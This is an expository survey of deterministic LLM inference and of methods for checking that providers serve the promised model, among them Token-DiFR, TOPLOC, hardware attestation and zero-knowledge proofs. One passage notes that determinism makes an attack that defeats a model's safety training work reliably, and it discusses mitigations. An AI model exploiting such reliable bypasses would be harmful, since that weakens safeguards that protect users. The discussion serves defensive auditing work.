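Users see only tokens that the check has confirmed or supplied, so a deviation in the fast run delays the reply but doesn't change it. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Checking longer stretches makes better use of the GPU but wastes more work after a mismatch. The engine recomputed 6.8 percent of tokens with stretches of 32 tokens and 46.4 percent with stretches of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

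LLM-42's main advantage is that it checks only the requests that ask for reproducible output. In the test with 11 requests, it generated 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of ordinary inference. On a server receiving 12 requests per second, the median time to complete a request rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds when 2 percent of requests needed reproducible output. When all of them did, LLM-42 could be slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. It also can't reuse stored results between conversation turns, because it processes prompts and generated text in different orders.

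*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second pass by fixing the batch shape. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches padded to the maximum size with dummy entries. In one example with 32 requests, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, and reports an overhead of 5.4 to 6.9 percent with batches of four.

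In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) present the general method with the lowest overhead so far. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, and that outputs vary with the batch because engines choose the kernel and its settings anew each time. Detent analyses the code that makes this choice and finds the few values through which the batch can affect it, six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It then fixes those values before the server starts, choosing the ones that run fastest on the expected traffic.

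On four H100s, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary inference, depending on the kind of traffic. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times. The largest ratios are inflated because they come from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them. On a single GPU with a smaller model, SGLang's mode added only 39 to 49 percent to the median time per request.

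Detent's speed depends on how well its values, which are chosen in advance, suit the traffic. One model took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents with values chosen for short chats as it did with values chosen for those documents. Changing the values can also change the replies, so an operator has to record which values were in use.

Xin and colleagues also measured the benefit to users by running Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K under three different loads. The ordinary engine's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, while the text from SGLang's deterministic mode never changed. Accuracy was similar with all the methods, at 93.5 to 94.2 percent.

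### Any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't make a model's output independent of how many GPUs share it. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues, whose work on tensor parallelism came up earlier, proposed kernels that do. Their kernels add the parts of every sum in a fixed tree. A sum of eight parts, for example, is always

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

These additions are grouped the same way whether one, two or four GPUs do them. A single GPU does them all. With two GPUs, each adds up half of the numbers and they combine the two totals. With four, each adds one pair, and the GPUs combine their totals in the tree's order.

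Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the AIME'24 problems in 12 configurations, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. With ordinary kernels, the 12 configurations produced 12 different texts for each problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to an average of 7.87, and adding the tree kernels reduced it to one.

At that time, the batch-invariant kernels didn't remove the effect of load when more than two GPUs shared a model. Two GPUs were unaffected because they have only two totals to add, and a + b always equals b + a. vLLM has since solved this problem by adding the GPUs' totals in a fixed order, but the output can still change if the operator changes the number of GPUs.

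Together, the tree kernels and batch-invariant kernels made generation 22 to 63 percent slower on four GPUs. They don't make results identical across different types of GPU, because the tensor cores still round differently. GPUs with the same architecture may be an exception, since Cankaya found identical internal values on two versions of the H100 and on the H200, but not on GPUs with different architectures.

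### Computing in higher precision

Yuan and colleagues make rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, without changing the order of addition. Running a model entirely in FP32 does this, but takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their scheme, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16, converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it, and does all arithmetic in FP32.

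LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, but it is probably no faster, since the arithmetic is the same and the conversions add work. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of one reasoning model's answers on MATH500 diverged between configurations, compared with nearly all in BF16.

This remedy helps with changes in load, number of GPUs and type of GPU, and it needs no special kernels. But it makes divergence rare without ruling it out, so it may be enough for comparing benchmark scores but not for a check that requires identical bits.

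### Whole numbers

Whole numbers add up exactly in any order, so a model that uses them should give the same output on different machines. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) tested this on Raspberry Pi computers, which use ARM processors like those in phones.

They first ran a small image classifier on four of these computers, which had three processor designs between them. In FP32, all four gave identical outputs on 1,000 pictures when they used the same type of kernel. Switching to another set of kernels on one computer changed the scores for all 1,000 pictures but none of the labels. After they converted the model to 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical on every computer and with both sets of kernels.

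Two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, gave the same result. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran the 8-bit versions on two processors that multiply integers with different instructions, and the outputs matched to the last bit on all 500 photographs. The models' intermediate results also matched on the 50 photographs for which they were compared.

The software multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the running total in 32 bits. Each product is at most about 16,000 in size, so a total can include about 131,000 products before it can overflow. The sums in these models are far shorter, so nothing needs rounding until the sum is complete.

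This rule does not hold on some Intel and AMD processors. One of their older instructions adds two products and caps the sum at 32,767, the largest signed 16-bit integer. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, but the instruction returns 32,767. The total therefore depends on which products the kernel pairs up. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra take this from the instruction's documentation and did not test such processors. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that adds products directly into a 32-bit total.

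Integer arithmetic made the larger classifiers 2.7 and 5 times as fast on the newer ARM processor, but on the older one ResNet50V2 ran no faster than in FP32. However, conversion slightly changes the model. The converted small classifier labelled 2.7 percent of pictures differently from its FP32 version, and the larger ones 8.0 and 6.8 percent. These changes were the same on both processors.

The study covers only image classifiers. Language models usually keep steps such as softmax in floating point even when their weights are integers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) specifies all the arithmetic in integers. Its language model gave identical logits on an ARM processor and an x86 processor, the type Intel and AMD make. The paper doesn't claim to match the speed of optimised floating-point software.

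Integer arithmetic may not be the only way to get the same results on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training is designed to produce the same bits on Nvidia GPUs, x86 and ARM processors, and Apple chips, so that anyone can check it by repeating any step on one of them.

### Which remedy reaches which goal

All of these remedies produce the same output every time the same batches are run, so the table covers the harder goals. Overheads are relative to ordinary inference on the same hardware and come from different models and tests.

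| Remedy | Same under every load | Same for any number of GPUs | Same on every kind of hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM and SGLang | Yes, for many models | No | No | 34% slower on one GPU; 1.6 to 10 times the latency on four |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for chosen requests | No | No | 3% more latency with 2% of requests chosen |
| CoRun | Yes | No | No | 68% more time per step in one example |
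| Detent | Yes, while its fixed values stay the same | No | No | 4–17% more latency |
| Tree kernels with batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Yes | No | 22–63% slower |
| LayerCast | Usually | Usually | Usually, across GPUs | About a third more memory than BF16; probably at least twice the time |
| 8-bit integers | Expected, but tested only on single pictures | Not tested | Yes, on the ARM processors tested | Often faster, but 3–8% of labels change |

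### Reinforcement learning

The strongest practical reason for exact agreement has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. An inference engine usually generates the answers because it is fast, and the training software recomputes the probability of every token to work out the adjustment. The engine and the training software use the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so the adjustment is calculated for a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers.

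In a test by Xin and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary inference engine and trainer computed identical probabilities for only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of tokens, depending on the training step. When both programs used the same kernels and fixed values, the probabilities matched for every token.

Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with three sets of kernels. It reached 60 percent accuracy with ordinary kernels, 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels and 73 percent with the tree kernels, which removed the mismatch completely.

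Xin and colleagues found a larger effect in a model with 1.5 billion weights. With the ordinary engine, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 training steps, and the model's accuracy on AIME'24 fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. With Detent, the reward rose to 0.843, and training took 18 percent longer per token.

They chose a training recipe that earlier researchers had seen collapse in BF16, so the result shows that the mismatch can ruin training, but not how often it does. Other remedies take less compute. Switching from BF16 to FP16 narrows the gap between the two programs, and some training methods reweight tokens to correct for it.

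Repeatable training is a separate benefit that makes faults easier to trace. LMSYS trained Qwen3-8B twice with deterministic settings and got identical training curves. But identical runs can still contain the same mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer, and LMSYS listed eliminating it entirely as future work.

### Does determinism hide what a model can do?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and they object to reducing these to one fixed reply per prompt. In their experiments, single deterministic runs overstated how reliably models handled reworded prompts. Such runs also missed abilities that appeared when the model had several attempts, and they weakened methods that compare several lines of reasoning. Rare dangerous replies appeared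 only after repeated sampling.

These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but reproducible computation doesn't require greedy decoding. An engine can choose tokens at random and repeat the same choices later if it records the seed, the number used to generate them.

SGLang's deterministic mode adds a random amount to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. It calculates these amounts from the seed so that each token is picked in proportion to its probability. The same seed and logits always give the same token, while a new seed draws a new sample. vLLM's documentation demonstrates its batch-invariant mode at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. Qin and colleagues include the state of the random sampler in their definition of determinism.

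With recorded seeds, a researcher can study the range of a model's behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous reply one time in a hundred, 1,000 different seeds should produce about ten such replies, and the researcher can reproduce each of them. Rounding noise at temperature zero would usually not produce a reply that rare, because it only swaps tokens that are almost tied.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish random sampling from numerical noise. One goal they prefer to bit-identical outputs is a stable distribution of replies, in which variation reflects "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise". Batch-invariant kernels help with that goal because they remove the noise without changing the sampling.

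The reply depends on the engine handling seeds correctly. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded replies changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule. The replies stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that once someone finds an attack that defeats a model's safety training, determinism makes it work reliably. This is true when the service uses greedy decoding or lets users choose the seed. A service can avoid most of the problem by picking a new seed for each request and keeping it private, and its engineers can still replay the attack to fix the weakness.

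Their stronger objection to making bit-identical output the default is that it adds overhead and most conversations gain little from it. They accept that it is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. LLM-42 takes a similar approach and turns on reproducible output only for requests that specify it.

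## Checking outputs computed by someone else

Customers of a language model service pay for computation on machines they never see. The provider promises a particular model, and sometimes a particular number format or type of chip. Customers also assume that nobody has altered the weights, added hidden instructions or changed how the software picks tokens. A provider can save money by breaking these promises, for example by rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, and most of the replies will look just as good.

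*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds billing to this list. Some services hide a reasoning model's working but charge for every token in it, so customers have to trust the provider's token count. A provider can also accidentally break a promise, as Anthropic's bugs showed, so a good check has to detect faults as well as fraud.

The obvious way to check an output is to run the same model on the same input and compare the results, as the auditor in *Hawkeye* does. An honest provider can fail this check, especially on a long reply, because the auditor's chip or kernels may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the provider did something else, such as serving a smaller model to save money.

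A checker can respond by pinning down everything that affects the arithmetic, or by deciding how much disagreement to accept.

### Repeating the computation to the last bit

Cankaya showed in June 2026 that exact repetition works with ordinary, unmodified serving software if the provider records:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
- how the server divides the model among its GPUs
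- the versions of all the software, and any kernels of the provider's own
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a server is running, and the last is one whole number per step. Servers that mix new prompts and half-finished replies in the same pass also have to record which was which and how long each text was. A checker with this record and the same type of chip should get the same bits, so any difference means the record is wrong.

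The provider can store a hash (a short digest) of the values from the end of the computation instead of the model's internal values themselves. Almost any earlier difference in the computation would change those final values.

A random sample is enough to catch a provider that falsifies its records regularly. If a share *p* of the records is false and the checker repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

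1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, a checker who repeats 3,200 randomly chosen computations has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, whether the provider handled a million requests that day or a billion.

A checker without the right GPU could use Cankaya's program, which imitates one on an ordinary processor. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from an attention step on a text of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 texts a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. This estimate includes a tenfold allowance for imitating the GPU's order of addition. The largest case in the paper, 32,000 texts a day of 100,000 tokens each, would take nearly 3,000 processors, which is more than the "tens to hundreds" stated in its conclusions.

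Exact repetition fails if a kernel uses atomic adds. Cankaya found atomic adds in some kernels that unpack weights stored as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, where they made the outputs of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, vary from run to run. A different kernel for the same kind of weights gave repeatable results. The experiments covered only Nvidia GPUs, and the imitation program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the design most leading models use.

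A match confirms the batch size only where the batch size affects the result. In Cankaya's tests, batch size had no effect on how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Batch-invariant kernels would make the last item on the list unnecessary, but the output would then contain no evidence about the batch.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which independent parties rerun a disputed request and check that the outputs are identical. A single different bit would make an honest provider look dishonest, so the service has to control every source of variation on its own machines. A customer can't demand this of a provider that chooses its hardware and software freely.

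### Checking a sample of internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that works when the provider and the checker have different equipment. The provider saves some of the model's internal values while the model writes a reply, and the checker later recomputes them from the finished text. Because the checker has every token, it can process the whole reply at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token.

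Saving all the values would take too much space. The last layer of a 70-billion-weight model produces 6.7 terabytes of values for 100,000 texts of 4,096 tokens each. TOPLOC saves only the 128 largest values at every 32nd token and packs each set, along with the values' positions, into 258 bytes, which reduces the total to about 3.3 gigabytes.

The largest values are the best to keep because rounding affects them least. A value near zero often results from two larger numbers almost cancelling, so a tiny deviation can change it completely. Ong and colleagues compared original and recomputed values for 2,000 texts. The exponent, which gives a number's rough size, matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest values but for only 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

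TOPLOC accepts a reply if few exponents differ and the remaining digits are close on average. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs passed on every combination of GPU type, number of GPUs and attention implementation. The check detected every change of model, prompt or precision they tried.

TOPLOC accepts honest runs from different GPUs, so a customer can't use it to find out which GPU the provider used. The same is true of any check that tolerates differences between chips. Customers who care which GPU was used need exact repetition, the fingerprinting methods described earlier or a statement generated by the chip.

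### DiFR: checking the tokens themselves

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025), short for "divergence from reference", presented two checks. One of them, Token-DiFR, needs only the provider's text, the seed and the sampling rules. vLLM, like SGLang's deterministic mode, picks tokens by adding random amounts to the logits, and anyone who knows the seed can recreate those amounts.

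1. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the provider's finished reply, which gives the logits at every position.
2. It adds the random amounts that the seed produces and finds the token with the highest total.
3. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from that highest total. The result is the score for that position.
4. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

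If T is the temperature and g the random amount, the score is

(logit + T × g of the checker's token) − (logit + T × g of the provider's token)

Suppose the checker gets a total of 21.30 for "cat" and 21.25 for "kitten". If the provider wrote "cat", the score is 0. If it wrote "kitten", the score is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it wrote "engine", with a total of 14, the score is 7.3, which is too large for rounding to explain. The method caps very high scores so that one odd token can't dominate the average.

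The seed leaves only one correct choice for nearly every token in a reply. Without it, many different replies would be legitimate, and the checker could judge only whether the one it received looked typical.

#### What the tests compared

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens. The checker ran vLLM in BF16 on one H200, an Nvidia GPU newer than the A100. The honest providers used the same settings but sometimes used A100s, four GPUs instead of one, or the Transformers library instead of vLLM.

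Each altered system differed in one respect. One stored the weights in 4 bits, another kept BF16 weights but stored the attention cache in 8 bits, a third raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and a fourth used the wrong seed. The table shows how often the provider's token matched the one the checker expected.

| Provider's system | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, same set-up as the checker | 99% | 100% |
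| Honest, four H200s | 99% | 98% |
| Honest, one A100 | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, Transformers library | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit attention cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Even with 4-bit weights, more than nine in ten tokens match what the honest model would have produced, so checking a short reply proves little. On Llama, every altered system agrees with the checker less often than every honest one. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the two groups overlap, because an honest system running on an A100 agrees less often than a system with the wrong temperature.

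#### Detection rates and false alarms

Karvonen and colleagues measured success with the AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered system gets a higher score than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also calculated a stricter version, limited to thresholds that falsely flag fewer than 1 percent of honest batches. The table gives the stricter version for Token-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, when the honest systems include both A100s and H200s.

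| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, according to the paper's abstract. This is the ordinary AUC, which covers all false-alarm rates. A checker who wants a false-alarm rate below 1 percent needs closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few replies.

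A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is low for a single audit but not for continuous monitoring. A customer who checked one batch an hour would accuse an honest provider about seven times a month. Requiring two alarms in a row would help if the alarms came from chance, but not if the honest provider used a set-up that the checker had never calibrated for, because that would raise the score every time.

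The checker could not detect the small rise in temperature, however many tokens it used. Karvonen and colleagues found that this was due to differences in hardware and software among the honest systems. When the provider had the same GPU, number of GPUs and engine as the checker, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the rise. On the two smaller models, mixing the honest systems made almost no difference.

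Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling bug, because one at Anthropic had gone unnoticed for weeks. One percent of the time, the faulty software ignored the logits and picked at random from the top 2 tokens in one version, or the top 32 in another. Token-DiFR found both versions easily on Llama. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, its usual average missed the top-2 version because the few bad tokens barely changed an average over thousands of good ones. A different average, which counted only the highest scores, detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. They therefore recommend running several scoring rules side by side.

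#### Which differences count as honest

Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers library out of their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B and reported those runs separately, because they judged the library's gap from the checker too large to count as harmless noise. Its average score was 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the 8-bit cache and 0.05 for the 4-bit weights. By this measure, a correct and widely used library was further from the checker than a model with heavily rounded weights.

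That is defensible, but it shows that the checker has to choose which systems count as honest before applying the mathematics. With a narrow choice, the check is sensitive but wrongly flags honest providers that use other software, while with a broad one it misses small changes. Unexplained variation also limits how much hidden information a checker can rule out in a provider's replies, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

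#### Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC

The other check, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values, as TOPLOC does. The provider combines all of them into a few numbers, using random weights that both sides know, rather than saving the largest values. The checker does the same with its own values and measures how far apart the two results are. Internal values differ slightly even when the tokens match, so each token provides more evidence.

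On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with a strict AUC of 0.985 using 2 tokens and 1.000 using 4. For the 8-bit cache, it needed 16 tokens to reach 0.998. It couldn't detect the wrong seed or the wrong temperature, because those affect only the choice of token, not the computation before it. For the same reason, Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC can show that the provider ran the model on a text, but not that the model wrote it.

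Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to catch small changes such as quantisation, which seems to contradict the perfect results of Ong and colleagues. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the values that TOPLOC saves, it detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. The saved values therefore contain enough information to detect this change, and the missed detections seem to come from the fixed threshold.

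Activation-DiFR needs less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. To let the checker detect the 8-bit cache on Llama with an AUC of 0.999, the provider has to send 0.31 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 0.63 with TOPLOC. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the provider had an A100 and the checker an H200, the figures were 7.25 and 32 bytes.

#### What a customer can use today

Both checks require a copy of the weights, so customers can use them only for open models. A company with a private model could still use them to monitor its own servers. At ordinary temperatures, Token-DiFR also requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to disclose its sampling method. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that providers agree on a standard sampling method. They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one verifies them.

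At temperature zero, no token is chosen at random, so a customer can run Token-DiFR on any open model without the provider's help. The result covers only requests at temperature zero, and the provider may handle other requests differently.

### Comparing statistics

A customer who can't get the seed can only test whether a provider's replies are typical of the promised model. The simplest measure is how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for changes such as quantisation, this measure needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR and is easier to cheat. It did better than Token-DiFR at detecting the small temperature change, which makes improbable tokens more common.

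Other tests compare whole sets of replies. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one of these, the rank-based uniformity test, typically needs 100 replies from the trusted copy for every prompt and can't reliably detect 8-bit weights.

Chauvin and colleagues test only whether a service has changed since the last check, which is easier to answer. Their method doesn't need the weights, so it also works on private models, as long as the service returns log-probabilities. It sends the letter "x" several times, requesting one token each time, and averages the log-probability of each candidate token. It then compares the averages from two periods. To judge whether chance could explain a difference, it shuffles the results between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled results differ by at least as much.

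In an evaluation on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of one weight in every 1,024. Its average AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that uses multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares whole replies. The uncertainty ranges of the best two overlap, so the test's clearer advantage is its cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the whole replies.

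### How much providers differ

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open models, though about four-fifths of the services ran open models.

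No provider confirmed any of these changes, so they remain suspected. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to questions about earlier cases. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new GPU or kernel. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, and Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

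Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. Groq's score was between those of the researchers' own BF16 copy and a copy with an 8-bit cache, which fits its claim to run close to BF16. SiliconFlow's score was near that of a copy with 8-bit weights, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score shows that a provider runs something different from the reference, but it doesn't identify the difference.

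The largest recorded differences are for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, which are requests that a model writes in a fixed format to use an outside program such as a search engine. It sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. The F1 score measures how closely the vendor's model and Moonshot's agree on when to call a tool, and a second measure gives the share of calls in a valid format. The table shows some results from November 15, 2025, for the September version of the model.

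| Who ran the model | Agreement with Moonshot (F1) | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM, the open engine | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang, the open engine | at least 80% | 73.1% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Repeated runs on Moonshot's own service don't agree perfectly either, because the test chooses tokens at random. Their F1 scores averaged 84 percent, with a minimum of 82.7, so Moonshot AI accepts any score above 80. Ten of the twelve outside vendors passed. The scores for Groq and Nebius are too low to be due to chance.

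The format errors probably have a simpler cause than rounding or fraud. Four vendors produced valid formats in 72 to 73 percent of calls, close to the result for plain SGLang, so they may have run a standard engine without guided encoding, which stops the model from writing tokens that would break the format. Moonshot advises vendors to add guided encoding and update their software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to debug the engine until it matched Moonshot's own service on this test.

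Moonshot sells the service it uses as the reference, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it published the test and half the data so that others could repeat the test. In 2026 it released a broader version with its K2.6 model. This version includes a mathematics test with very long answers, to catch cache bugs and quantisation that short tests miss, and a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the strange scores came from wrong decoding settings, and that differences between its own service and other companies' were still widespread after it enforced the correct settings.

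### A signed statement from the chip

Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software was loaded on someone else's machine, without comparing outputs. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs a statement about it with a secret key from the factory. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key.

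If the signed software includes the model and the serving program, the statement can cover the model, the number format and the chip. This check also works for private models, because an auditor can approve the measurements without publishing the weights. Rounding differences don't affect it, because it doesn't require recomputing the output.

Attestation on an H100 adds about 20 percent overhead, according to Guo and colleagues. Only certain Nvidia GPUs support it, and Guo and colleagues expect that a provider using Google's or Amazon's chips would need a costly redesign. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's protection against tampering. A genuine signature shows which program ran, but not that the program was free of bugs, so an attested server with a faulty kernel would still give bad answers.

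### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a stated result. The customer can check it without seeing the weights or trusting any hardware. In principle this is the strongest evidence available, but producing it is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for the system zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, and about 2,646 seconds per token for a more recent system with a 7-billion-weight model.

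Ong and colleagues extrapolate from zkLLM that proving a 2,000-token reply would take weeks, assuming a separate proof for every token. A proof that covered the finished reply in a single pass, as TOPLOC's own check does, might take far less time, though still much more than generating the reply.

Rounding causes a further difficulty because these proofs need a computation with exactly one right answer. Existing systems therefore run the model entirely in integers, which is inefficient on current GPUs. A proof about an integer version of the model also does not verify the floating-point version that a provider normally runs.

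IMMACULATE, a framework Guo and colleagues presented in February 2026, avoids both problems. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and demands proof for those alone. The proof shows how far the provider's logits are from those an ideal, full-precision version of the model would give for the same tokens, so the logits don't have to match exactly. Over many requests, an honest provider's distances stay within a typical range, while a substitute model or coarser rounding increases them. The audit also detects extra tokens on the bill, because the model would not have produced them.

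The overhead is about 1 percent of the service's capacity, because the provider proves so few requests. In one example, the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, and the test detects only 1 percent of the affected replies. Auditing about 3,000 requests would then catch the provider 95 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests and can't tell which ones come from the auditor, so a provider that cheated only one customer would probably not be caught.

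### Recomputing a training run

Checkers face the same problem when they want to know what data a model learned from, for example because a law forbids the use of certain private records. The model's owner can keep a training record, which lists the examples used in each step and the weights before and after it. A checker loads the weights saved before a step, repeats the step with the listed examples, and compares the result with the weights saved after it.

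Some researchers had warned that an owner could list different examples that produce nearly the same weights, and that a checker would mistake the remaining difference for rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested this by measuring how large the differences are when the owner is honest. Their results are now dated, and their largest network had only 5.7 million weights.

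For a small image classifier trained in FP32, repeating a training step on the same GPU gave weights that differed from the original result by a total distance of about 0.00000001. Repeating it on a different GPU increased the difference to 0.0000001. Deterministic settings eliminated the difference on the same GPU, but the difference between GPUs was 0.000001, larger than without those settings. Training in BF16 made the differences up to a thousand times larger.

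False records were usually easy to recognise. When every example in a step was false, the difference was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in FP32 and about 100 times in BF16, where honest errors are larger. When only one example was false, this ratio varied widely and was sometimes small.

The checker still has to decide how much error to allow. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a checker who measures errors of 0.00000001 on an RTX 4090 and allows no more than that. An honest owner who trained the model on a V100 would fail the check. Other researchers had argued that a checker should allow no error at all. Suliman and colleagues consider this realistic only if the original hardware and software are available.

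More recent work has tried to remove the error instead of measuring it. Cankaya's exact method covers only inference, and Cankaya warns that training uses atomic adds in more places. However, deterministic replacements exist, and DeepSeek has adopted them. If training gives the same bits on several kinds of hardware, which is a goal of *OPEN-1B*, a checker could set the threshold to zero without access to the original machines.
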